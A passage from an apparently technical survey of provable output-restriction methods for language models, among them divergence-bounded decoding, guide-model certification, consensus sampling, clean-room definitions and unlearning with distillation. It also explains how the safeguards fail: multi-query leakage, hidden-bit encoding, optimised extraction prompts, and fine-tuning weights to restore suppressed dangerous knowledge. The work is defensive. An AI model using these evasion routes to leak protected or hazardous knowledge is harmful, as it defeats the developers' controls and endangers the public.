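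Accurate biographies are a good result for copyright purposes, because copyright doesn't protect facts. They also show that M reveals a great deal beyond R, since someone who wants facts about people gets far more from M than from TinyComma. A tighter budget would reduce this, but it would also suppress harmless rare facts, because a fact that only p has learned produces the same large log ratios as a memorised sentence.

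### What the average budget rules out

Because the budget limits average KL divergence, it doesn't support the event bound. The argument used earlier for a budget of 10 bits gives a weaker limit. For a total budget of K bits,

M(E|x) ≤ (K + 1) / log₂(1/R(E|x)).

The experiments used allowances from 0.1 to 20 nats per token or byte (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). A 64-token passage at the median Vijayavallabh measured has probability 2⁻²⁹⁵ under the reference. An allowance of 0.1 nats per token totals 9.2 bits for this passage, so M reproduces it at most 3.5% of the time. The limit rises to 32% at 1 nat per token, and at 4 nats or more the allowance sets no limit.

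M usually does much better than this. Suppose R gives each token in the passage a probability of about 4%, while p gives each one a probability close to 1. With an allowance of 0.1 nats, M picks each correct token about 16% of the time, so it produces the whole passage with probability about 2⁻¹⁷².

Short pieces of knowledge are a harder case. Suppose an answer depends on one word, such as the name of a reagent. R would write that word one time in a million, and p would write it almost always. If the two models agree on the 100 tokens before it, the unused allowance has grown to about 14.6 bits, and M writes the word about three quarters of the time. An adversary might arrange this by asking for a long, conventional introduction.

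A variant in *Anchored Decoding* limits maximum KL divergence instead. It multiplies p's probabilities by a constant, caps each at 2ᵇ times R's probability, where b is the number of bits available, and chooses the constant so that the results add up to 1. This version does support the event bound, so M would write the reagent's name only a little over 2% of the time. In the experiments, it gave a better trade-off between fluency and copying than the average-KL version, but a worse one between factual accuracy and copying. For dangerous knowledge, the stronger guarantee seems worth the worse trade-off on accuracy.

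### A guide model that never receives the prompt

In Anchored Decoding, R receives the same prompt as p, so an adversary can try to influence both. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a reference model that never receives the prompt. Its example is a company that wants its medical chatbot to answer only medical questions, whatever users type.

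Their method, VALID, needs a strong model p and a small "guide" model G, trained from scratch on permitted text. The developer also chooses a threshold of k bits per token and a maximum number of attempts T. VALID then works as follows:

1. The strong model p writes a complete answer y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The guide computes G(y), the probability of that answer without any prompt.
3. If log₂(p(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, the user receives y.
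4. Otherwise the program discards y and tries again. After T failures it declines to answer.

A prompt can change p(y|x) but not G(y). Suppose a user types "Repeat after me: The cow drinks milk". This makes the sentence very likely under p but no more likely under G, so the ratio p(y|x)/G(y) rises and the program may reject the sentence. To get a rejected sentence accepted, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes p less likely to write it, which means p will rarely write the sentence even though it would now pass the check.

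As with CP-k, the program accepts y only if p(y|x) is within the limit, so the user receives y with probability at most 2^(kN) G(y) in any one attempt. There are at most T attempts, so for every prompt x

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

For example, let k = 5 and T = 4, and suppose G gives a forbidden answer of 20 tokens an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰ per token. Then G(y) is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 4 × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁸, so no prompt will make M produce that answer in practice. If G gives a permitted answer of the same length an average probability of 2⁻⁴ per token, the bound is 2²², which is more than 1 and so doesn't limit how often M can give that answer.

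The bound is much weaker for short answers. For a forbidden answer of two tokens, again with probability 2⁻¹⁰ each, it is 2¹⁰ × 4 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%.

The bound also applies to only one exact wording at a time. If each of the 20 positions in the forbidden answer has four interchangeable words, there are 2⁴⁰ versions, and the bound on the probability of producing any of them is 2⁻⁵⁸. This is still tiny, but a real recipe has versions of many lengths and structures that nobody can list. Emde and colleagues accept that they can't add up the bound over every forbidden answer, so they report the largest bound among the forbidden answers in a test set.

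They tested three domains:

| Permitted domain | Strong model | Parameters in the guide | Forbidden text in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million | Film reviews, the Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109 million | News on other subjects, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million | Answers to general questions |

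When k was set so that the program wrongly rejected 10% of permitted answers, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the forbidden answers in each of the three domains. In the medical test, the median bound was about 10²⁴ times smaller than the answer's probability under p with an ordinary prompt.

To bring the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every forbidden answer in the medical test set, the program had to reject 15% of permitted answers. Emde and colleagues also used PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, and counted a question as answered correctly only if p chose the right option and the program accepted the correct written answer. The score was 73.4% without the restriction, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

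How small the bound should be depends on how many requests the service answers. Emde and colleagues conclude that a service answering 10 requests a second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. Ten requests a second is 315,360,000 a year, so the bound is, more precisely, about 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. A service with that bound would score between 48% and 67% on the medical benchmark. If every user were an attacker who had found the best possible prompt, a bound of 10⁻⁵ would allow about 3,150 forbidden answers a year, or nearly nine a day.

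This calculation covers only one particular answer. If a thousand forbidden answers each reach the limit of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ for a prompt that everyone uses, the service could give a thousand of them a year.

Withholding the prompt from G has disadvantages too. G(y) is the same whether "Once a year" answers a question about tax returns or one about showers, though it's a good answer only to the first. M may also refuse to repeat a forbidden text that the user has just pasted in, although the user would learn nothing from it. And a guide this small can't reliably distinguish a true statement from its opposite, so VALID may keep a chatbot on topic without making its advice correct.

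The tests are also easier than the task of removing a dangerous topic from a general model. Most of the general questions in the test set have little to do with medicine, whereas a text on nerve agents shares much of its vocabulary with one on pesticides. A guide trained on all of chemistry except nerve agents would probably give both texts similar probabilities, so no threshold would separate them well.

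With k = 5 and T = 4, VALID's budget is 102 bits for a 20-token answer. Like the 500-bit budget in the CP-k image test, this is far too large to show that someone could have got the same answers from the reference. The certificate is useful only because G(y) is so small.

### Agreement among several models

A developer may have several models without knowing which of them are safe. Consensus sampling, the algorithm by Kalai and colleagues, needs only an estimate of how many are. Let there be n models, of which the developer believes at least s are safe. In each round, the program picks one model at random, draws an answer y from it, and accepts y with probability

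(mean of the s smallest probabilities that the models give y) ÷ (mean of all n probabilities).

After T rounds without an accepted answer, it abstains.

Suppose models A and B rarely give a certain recipe and C usually gives it. With n = 3 and s = 2, the probabilities might be:

| Answer | A | B | C | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
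| Recipe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.010 | 3% |
| Harmless answer 1 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.225 | 65% |
| Harmless answer 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.225 | 65% |

In one round, the program draws the recipe with probability 0.307 and accepts 3% of those draws, so it outputs the recipe with probability 0.01. It outputs each harmless answer with probability 0.225 and rejects the draw 54% of the time. With five rounds, the program outputs the recipe 2.1% of the time and abstains 4.6% of the time. Picking one of the three models at random would output the recipe 31% of the time.

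The general guarantee holds for the same reason. The probability of drawing y and accepting it in one round is the mean of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to y. This is no larger than the mean over any s of the models, including the s that are safest for a given set of dangerous answers, whichever they are. Over T rounds the probability can grow by a factor of at most T, so the limit here is 5 × 0.01 = 5%.

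Kalai and colleagues also prove a version with a simulator, which draws T answers from the safe models alone. A helper who knows all n models tells the simulator which answer to output, or to abstain. If the helper chooses by the right rule, the simulator's output has exactly the same distribution as M's. The helper sends a number from 1 to T + 1, so the unsafe models contribute at most log₂(T + 1) bits, or about 2.6 for five rounds. This guarantee is close to the oracle measure of Goldreich and Petrank and is the most direct simulation guarantee of the methods here.

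A few bits can matter, as with the sixteen published routes of which only one works. Suppose A and B name a route at random, C always names the working one, and T is 15, which allows the four bits needed to identify the route. M names the working route only 12% of the time, but that is twice as often as a random guess, and someone who asks many times could still notice which route comes up most often.

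The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of s. If A, B and C all give the recipe with probability 0.9, the two means are equal, and the program accepts the recipe whenever it comes up. If only A lacks the recipe but the developer sets s to 2, the two smallest probabilities are 0.01 and 0.9, and M gives the recipe 45.5% of the time in the first round alone. Setting s to 1 would fix this, but then M would abstain if any one model gave every normal answer a probability near zero. Dangerous knowledge in textbooks and journals is likely to be in every model trained on the open web, so adding more such models doesn't help.

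The other difficulty is that the safe models have to agree often enough. If the two safe models in a group of three have an overlap of 0.2 (one minus their total variation distance), the probability of abstaining after T rounds is at most 0.9ᵀ, so guaranteeing a probability below 5% takes 29 rounds. As with CP-Δ, separately trained models may overlap very little on long texts, and M would then almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for short, constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula.

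One experiment tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. Two sources generated ordinary pictures with the image generator Janus-Pro-7B, and a third used the same generator to hide a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could also be as high as 12%.

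A second experiment used strings of 64 bits, some of which spelled out a secret. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much better than short ones, because safe sources often produce a secret of one or two bits by chance.

### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes "reliable consensus sampling", which always returns an answer. If all T rounds fail, the program keeps up to s of the rejected answers, choosing those with the highest chances of acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, and it returns the answer with the largest sum.

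The probability of a dangerous answer is now at most the old limit plus the probability that all T rounds fail and the fallback returns something dangerous. In the example with A, B and C, all five rounds fail 4.6% of the time, so the chance of the recipe rises from 2.1% to at most 6.7%. The fallback is risky because it favours answers that at least one model gives a very high probability. If the recipe is one of the two finalists, the fallback always returns it, because C gives it a probability of 0.9 and no model gives a harmless answer more than 0.59.

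The paper argues that the extra risk becomes negligible as T grows, because safe models always overlap a little. But the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. If one round succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, the program will almost certainly reach the fallback even after a billion rounds, so the guarantee provides almost no assurance.

The experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of real ones. With unsafe models in the minority, 83% of the variant's answers came from safe models, while the original algorithm returned an answer from a safe model only 20% of the time. The paper presents this difference as a large gain in safety. However, the original abstained 72% of the time, so it returned an answer from an unsafe model about 8% of the time, compared with 17% for the variant. When the unsafe models worked together, these figures were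 about 16% and 32%. The variant is more useful for ordinary questions, but the original is safer for dangerous ones, where a refusal does no harm.

### Keeping the strong model on the provider's servers

These methods restrict the strong model through a program that mixes its probabilities or rejects its answers. They leave its weights unchanged, so a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent keeps that ability. The guarantees therefore cover only black-box access to the whole system. Anyone who gets the weights of p can run it without R or G, and anyone who gets C can prompt it directly for the recipe.

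The provider therefore has to keep the strong model's weights secret and send every answer through the program, including answers to its own staff and to automated agents. The references are less sensitive. For example, TinyComma is public, and publishing it gives nobody access to what Llama has memorised. G is an exception, because an attacker who can compute G(y) can more easily work out which answers VALID will accept, although the bound still holds.

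The program also needs the models' exact output probabilities. A company that runs its own models has these, but one that rents access to several competitors' models often doesn't, which limits who can use consensus sampling.

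## Many queries and prompts that carry information

The budgets in the last two sections apply to one answer at a time, but most services let people ask as many questions as they like. Suppose the divergence budget is 0.1 bits, so no answer is more than 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07 times as probable under M as under R. Over 1,000 questions the budget adds up to 100 bits, so a particular set of answers can be up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as probable under M as under R.

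To see why, write the probability of a whole conversation as a product, with one factor for each question (given the conversation so far) and one for each answer. The same user asks the same questions with the same probabilities whichever model is answering, so those factors cancel when we compare M with R. That leaves m answers, each with a ratio of at most 2ᵏ. For any set E of conversations,

M(E) ≤ 2^(mk) R(E).

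This also holds if the user bases each question on the earlier answers.

### What many small leaks add up to

The total is only an upper limit, but a few bits per answer can be enough to reveal a secret. In the earlier example of consensus sampling with sixteen published routes, M named the working route about 12% of the time, compared with 6% for a safe model, a difference of less than one bit per answer. Over 1,000 answers, M names the working route about 118 times and each of the others about 59 times, so the user can tell which one works. The user could not learn this from 1,000 answers by the safe model.

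The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the secret has to appear in a single answer. Vijayavallabh considers a service that draws 64 answers from R and lets a scoring program choose one, so each choice can carry up to 6 bits. A typical protected passage of 50 tokens has a probability of about 2⁻²³⁰ under R. Even after 10,000 questions, the chance that any single answer contains the passage is below 10⁻⁶⁰. But a scoring program that knows the passage could encode it in its choices over many questions. The 6-bit limit rules this out for only 38 questions, since 39 × 6 is more than 230. If users can pool their answers, those 38 questions are the total for all users combined. Using a scoring program that doesn't know the passage removes the danger in practice but doesn't change the mathematical guarantee.

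Small leaks can also depend on each other. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from several questions fixed in advance is at most the sum of the separate leakages plus a term for the dependence between the answers. If one answer contains the key of a one-time pad and another contains the ciphertext, all the leakage is in the dependence term.

In a similar court case, plaintiffs argued that people could piece together the short snippets of copyrighted books that Google Books showed its users. According to Elkin-Koren and colleagues, the court dismissed the claim only because Google limited the number of snippets and blocked some pages entirely.

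Some guarantees don't add up at all. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study systems that must credit any document that significantly influences their output. When a system doesn't credit a document, its output must have nearly the same distribution as if the document were missing. They construct a system that meets this requirement perfectly for each token but fails it for the whole output:

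- The first token is "a" with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise "b", with or without the document.
- After "a", a system without the document always writes "b". With the document, it writes "b" without credit half the time and "a" with credit half the time.
- After "b", the system always writes "a", and it credits the document if it has it.

With the document, every uncredited output is "ab", but the system writes "ab" only 1% of the time without it. Selecting the uncredited outputs changes the odds of the first token, which a check on one token at a time can't detect. A developer who examines only conversations that passed a filter could make a similar mistake.

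### Rebuilding a dataset from coin tosses

A model can stay within k bits of pure noise on every prompt, however small k is, and still let a user rebuild its entire training set. Cohen proves this with a reference model that prints the result of a fair coin toss and whose output therefore contains no information about any work. The model M reads the prompt as a number j, looks up bit j of the training data, and prints the correct bit slightly more often than the wrong one.

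With k = 0.1, M can print the correct bit 53.6% of the time, so a user who asks for the same bit repeatedly and takes the majority answer will eventually get it right. For a page of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, about 5,300 questions per bit, or 42 million in total, are enough to get the whole page right with probability 99%. With k = 1, M can print the correct bit every time, so 8,000 questions are enough. With k = 10, it can print ten bits at once, so 800 are enough. Halving a small k roughly quadruples the number of questions, but the user can still recover the page.

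A chatbot that prints coin tosses would be of little use, but Cohen points out that the same method works with realistic text. A hash function can assign a 0 or a 1 to every possible answer, and M can slightly favour answers that match the bit being revealed, while each answer still looks ordinary.

This model satisfies near access-freeness but fails the simulation-based definition. The adversary outputs the page with probability 99%, while a simulator with access only to the coin-tossing model does so with probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰.

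### A prompt that names only the ideas

In Cohen's other example, a single question is enough. Copyright protects the expression in a work but not its ideas, so a user may freely describe the ideas in a prompt. Suppose a training algorithm produces an ordinary model and also builds a lookup table, with the ideas of each work as the key and its full text as the value. If a prompt matches a key, the model prints the work. Otherwise it answers normally. Somebody who asks for a rhyming book of advice about setting out in life might then get the complete text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

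Combining two such models with CP-Δ doesn't help. Suppose the work is in the training data of q₁ but not of q₂. Given the ideas, q₁ always prints the work, while q₂ writes it by chance with probability, say, 2⁻²⁹⁵. Since q₁ gives every other output probability zero, the minimum of the two models' probabilities is zero for every output except the work. CP-Δ then scales the remaining 2⁻²⁹⁵ up to 1, so M always prints the work.

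The theorem about CP-Δ still holds because the 295-bit budget for this prompt rules nothing out. CP-k with a threshold of 10 bits would at least be safer, since it would reject every draw and never answer. Segal and colleagues accept that such budgets can be too large to mean anything in practice.

There is some evidence that real systems have a similar weakness. Cohen discusses experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a variant of CP-k. Prompting with a training image's original caption produced a copy 0.40% of the time, and an optimised prompt did so 8.52% of the time. Generating repeatedly and keeping the closest result raised these rates to 13.64% and 77.36%. The higher rates are less convincing, because an attacker needs the original image to choose the closest result and could submit that image instead. The variant also accepted a fixed share of draws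 instead of using a fixed threshold, so the theorem for CP-k doesn't apply to it directly.

### Tainted training

Cohen calls a training algorithm "tainted" if there is one user who, for every dataset D and every work w in D, can use only the ideas of w and the trained model to produce something substantially similar to a work in D with probability above 99%.

The user has to be chosen before the dataset. For any particular dataset, some user already knows one of its poems by heart and types it out, whatever the model does. That copying is the user's fault. Nobody can know a work from every possible dataset in advance, so a single user who copies a work from each of them must be getting the text from the model. Fixing a simulator before testers draw a secret code works for the same reason.

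An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model isn't tainted. Suppose two works share the same ideas but express them so differently that nothing is similar to both. A user with those ideas behaves the same way whichever work is in the dataset, so the user can't produce something similar to that work more than half the time in both cases.

The lookup table is tainted even after CP-Δ, and so is the algorithm that hides data in coin tosses. Cohen concludes that near access-freeness is too weak, because any useful definition of copyright protection should at least exclude tainted training.

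### Comparing whole interactions

Cohen's own definition borrows from reverse engineering. A company that wants to build a compatible product can give its engineers a description of what the original does without letting them see the original. If they work in such a "clean room", any similarity to the original is a coincidence.

For a model, the two experiments are:

- **Real:** The developer trains on the dataset D. A user with auxiliary information z talks to the model for as long as they like and then produces a work.
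- **Clean room:** The developer removes a copyrighted work c and everything derived from it, and trains again. The same user, with the same z, talks to this model and produces a work.

A user is β-blameless if, for every c and every z, their result in the clean room has probability at most β of being substantially similar to c or to any other copyrighted work that D gives no access to. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has probability at most κ of copying any copyrighted work in the real experiment.

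The limit κ applies to the final result, so many small leaks can't add up to more than it allows. The definition also allows z to contain copyrighted text. A children's author may own a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham* and still count as blameless, as long as they are careful not to copy it. A user who repeats z is not blameless, because z could be a protected book.

A simulator may work quite differently from the adversary it imitates, but here, as with S = A, the user is the same in both experiments. The definition is looser than S = A because it covers only copying, not other differences between the models, and because it gives no guarantee for users who would have copied in the clean room anyway.

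Clean training can't be tainted if there are enough ways to express the same ideas. When β is one in a million, a million expressions of one idea are enough, provided that no work is similar to two of them. A user who knows only the idea can't guess which expression the developer removed, so the user is blameless for at least one expression. If the training were tainted, the same user would copy that expression more than 99% of the time in the real experiment.

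The weakness is that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen conjectures that a careful person can keep β to about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but admits having no good argument for this except that people manage to write original things despite all they have read.

### Differential privacy and golden datasets

Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no two items in it derive from the same copyrighted work. For example, a golden dataset could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright.

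Let N be the number of copyrighted works to which the dataset gives access. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, it is (κ, β)-clean whenever

κ ≥ (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ.

In a golden dataset, at most one item is c or derived from it, so differential privacy limits how much removing c and everything derived from it can change the trained model's distribution. Everything the user does afterwards depends on the data only through the model, so the same limit applies to the user's final result. For each c, the probability of copying is at most e^ε β + δ. Summing over N works gives the main part of the formula, and the extra β covers works to which the dataset gives no access.

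The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. Training fixes the privacy bound, so it is the same for a million prompts as for one. A separate privacy budget for each answer can't achieve this.

The guarantee still requires a very small β. With ε = 5, δ = 0 and N = 200,000, the factor in front of β is about 148.4 × 200,000 ≈ 29.7 million. A novelist who accepts a risk of κ = 10⁻⁹ needs β to be about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and somebody writing a wedding toast who accepts κ = 0.1 needs about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. Cohen's rounded values for these two cases, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, are too large by factors of about 30 and 300. At β = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives an upper bound of about 30, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Even at β = 10⁻⁹, the most optimistic of Cohen's conjectures, the formula guarantees only that the risk is below 3%.

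The guarantee is stronger for smaller datasets. With ε = 1 and N = 20,000, β = 10⁻⁹ guarantees a risk below 0.006%. Summing the risk over all N works also overestimates it, because a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 20 works share the ideas that interest a user, it should be possible to replace N = 200,000 with 20, which would lower the limit on the risk for ε = 5 to about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

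For dangerous knowledge, the golden condition is the main obstacle. A thousand papers about one nerve agent are the opposite of a golden dataset.

### Completed tasks as the unit of comparison

We can adapt the clean-room definition to capabilities by replacing the blameless user with one who would fail without M. Anyone who would complete a dangerous task at most a fraction β of the time with R must then complete it at most a fraction κ of the time with M. An attempt includes everything the person does to complete the task, such as weeks of questions, web searches, software and laboratory work. An advantage over copyright is that testers can estimate β by having people attempt the task, or a safer substitute, with R.

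Two trials with human participants come close to this, although their ideal experiment used the internet instead of a reference model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

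Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the trial. At 0.1 bits per answer, the total budget would be 90 bits. Participants would have used up Vijayavallabh's 38 questions on the second day.

The result depends on what counts as success. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. The trial was too small to settle the question for completed tasks, because the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial can't rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate, so it can't verify a δ of 0.01.

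Results are very different for questions answered at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a more skilful user could have got more out of them.

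Both trials used models from mid-2025 or earlier, which are far less capable than current ones, so the effect sizes are out of date. But the contrast between the trials is a good reason not to treat correct answers as a substitute for completed tasks.

### When the prompt already contains the knowledge

The point Vyas and colleagues make about copying a pasted text also applies to dangerous knowledge. If the prompt already contains the knowledge, the real and ideal experiments both succeed in reproducing it, so the definition is not violated and the user learns nothing new.

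The prompt often contains only part of the knowledge. If a user types the first 15 bits of a secret 20-bit code and M completes it, M has contributed 5 bits, because R would output the other 5 correctly only one time in 32.

An evaluator has to give R the same prompt as M, because checking whether the prompt contains the answer isn't enough. Suppose a user pastes in ten papers, none of which describes the complete synthesis, and M can combine them but R can't. Both models received the same information, so the difference comes from M's ability to use it. If that ability is part of the target knowledge, M fails the test.

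Copyright and safety also differ in what a prompt may contain without giving away the secret. A prompt that summarizes a novel's plot contains none of the protected text, but one that summarizes a synthesis may contain all the dangerous knowledge.

Evaluations should therefore report what the attacker knew. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) recommends this for research on extracting protected works, along with checking whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original. An expert who writes detailed prompts and recognises the right answer may be supplying much of the knowledge that evaluators attribute to the model.

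Giving both sides more information can hide a real difference between them. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the paper that describes the underlying method, which they note probably reduced the measurable benefit of the models. The same models might have helped someone more if that person had to find the paper first, so a result for one choice of z may not hold for others.

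Vijayavallabh proposes estimating how often the reference model R produces a near copy of a passage by sampling R's answers to a prompt. If 19,200 answers include no near copy, then with 95% confidence R's rate is below about 0.016%, and a service that picks the best of 64 answers from R returns a near copy less than 1% of the time. These bounds cover only the prompt that the testers used, and pasting the passage into that prompt could raise R's rate to nearly 100%.

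## When the adversary holds the weights

Limits on a model's answers give no protection once people can download the model, because they can then retrain it, compress it or read its weights directly. The white-box version of the definition therefore gives the adversary A the weights of M, written w_M, and gives the simulator S the weights of R, written w_R. M reveals nothing beyond R if, for every A within the budget, there is an S with the same computing power such that, for every z and every test D,

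|Pr[D(z, A(w_M, z)) = 1] − Pr[D(z, S(w_R, z)) = 1]| ≤ δ.

Any data that A uses for fine-tuning is part of the auxiliary input z, so S can fine-tune R on the same data.

A model can satisfy the black-box definition perfectly and fail this one. Suppose M is a copy of R, except that M's file also contains a secret 20-bit code, stored in weights that the network multiplies by zero. Nobody can get the code by prompting, because M's answers are exactly R's. But anyone who opens the file can read it, while S can do no better than guessing.

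The opposite can also happen, because S gains access to weights along with A. Suppose R refuses every chemistry question and M is R without the refusals. If both can only send prompts, A gets answers from M that S can't get from R, so M fails. With R's weights, however, S can fine-tune away the refusals, so M passes.

### Comparing two learning curves

Fine-tuning is the most obvious use of the weights, and it leads to a practical test. Testers fine-tune M on material about the target knowledge, measure its score at intervals, and do the same with R. Here is an invented example with four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%:

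| Fine-tuning steps | M | R | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 50 | 58% | 28% | 30 |
| 100 | 66% | 33% | 33 |
| 500 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| 2,000 | 72% | 71% | 1 |

If D asks one question at random and returns 1 for a correct answer, its distinguishing advantage equals the gap. The gap reaches 33 points, so M fails for any δ below 0.33. A tester who looked only at the first or last row would see almost no difference.

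We can also compare how many training steps the two models need to reach the same score. M reaches 58% in 50 steps and R needs 500, so an adversary who starts from M saves nine tenths of the training. This saving hardly matters if 500 steps cost a few dollars. For a dangerous subject, good training material may be harder to get than computing time, so testers should also plot the scores against the number of training documents.

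As with prompts, testers should tune the training settings to each model separately. Even then, the curves cover only one kind of attack, so a large gap shows that M fails, while a small gap is only evidence that it passes. (Success in the white-box distinguishing game would be stronger evidence.)

### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

Under the definition, M fails a relearning test only if it is easier to teach than R. Successful relearning alone is not a failure, because with enough data people can teach almost any model almost anything. If the fine-tuning data contains the whole recipe, R learns it too, so the adversary did not need M.

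The test needs R's curve because fine-tuning can improve a model's answers about facts it never learned. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 questions about fictitious authors. The questions came from a benchmark newer than the model, so it couldn't have known the answers. But it became significantly better at questions about other fictitious authors, because the questions shared patterns that had nothing to do with any one author. If this had been an unlearned model, a tester with no reference might have concluded that it was recovering the forgotten facts.

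Prompts can also carry information into a model. Feng and colleagues consider an attack that puts an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. With about 32,000 possible tokens, the string can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers that the attack obtained amount to about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore have contained the answers, though this doesn't prove that it did. Feng and colleagues recommend an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an evaluation may add. The simulation-based definition instead gives S whatever information A had when it built the string.

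Sometimes the fine-tuning data is too small to explain why a model's score recovers. In an earlier experiment that Feng and colleagues cite, an unlearned model scored 29.9% on biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that stands in for dangerous knowledge. After fine-tuning on only five samples of harmless text, it scored 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. Five harmless samples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

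The format of the questions matters too. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models regained the original score when scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D, but often not when scored by the probabilities of the answers' full text. A developer who reports only one format could miss a gap that appears in another.

### Two students with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared such curves for models with almost identical outputs, using a language task and an arithmetic task. In the language task, the target knowledge was Korean and the models had 100 million parameters. The original model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and R trained only on the English. In the arithmetic task, the models had 300 million parameters. The original learned all four operations, while R learned only addition and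 subtraction.

They then used distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's output probabilities. R was the teacher for two students, one that started with the original model's weights and one that started with random weights. The training text covered both the permitted and the forbidden subject, and the KL divergence between each student and R fell to nearly zero.

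Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned R and both students on the forbidden subject for 500 steps. In the language task, this used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's training data. They tried ten learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and recorded the attacker's best result at each point.

The student that started from the original model relearned Korean, multiplication and division much faster than R did at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned them at almost the same speed as R. So M can look just like R to people who send prompts, yet someone who holds its weights may need far less training to restore the lost abilities.

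In a simplified picture, the network keeps everything it learned about Korean but also has a small switch that turns that knowledge off. Distillation can match R's outputs just by adding the switch, and fine-tuning only has to remove it. The real mechanism is probably more complicated.

Under the simulation-based definition, δ is zero for every attack on the student initialized with random weights. That student depends only on R's outputs, the training text and random choices, so a simulator with R and the same text can repeat the distillation and give A a student with exactly the same distribution. This proof fails for the student initialized with the original model's weights, because the simulator doesn't have them.

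This simulator needs enough computing time to train a whole model, which may be far more than A has. For a simulator with A's budget, we still have to rely on the measured curves.

Even in the black-box setting, the experiment doesn't rule out large differences on unusual prompts, because it averaged the KL divergence over ordinary text.

### Adding noise before distillation

A developer who already had R could simply release it, so Lee and colleagues tried the same thing with an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed the forbidden subject with an ordinary unlearning method, which needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, and then distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. With all three unlearning methods they tested, the student relearned the subject more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as R.

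The proof no longer applies, because the teacher once had the target knowledge and its outputs may still reveal some of it. The results also depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, they were weakest with RMU, a method that pushes the network's internal activations on forbidden text towards a random direction. The RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of the forbidden problems correctly and only 62% of the permitted ones. A teacher trained to be as uncertain as possible about forbidden problems scored 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

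Training a student from random weights is expensive. A cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it:

1. Suppress the forbidden subject with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Replace each weight θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise, α controls how much of the old weight to discard, and β scales the noise.
3. Distil the unlearned model into this damaged copy until the copy reaches 95% of its teacher's performance on permitted subjects, or has been through the training data once.

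Suppose a weight is 0.5, the noise is 0.3, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights.

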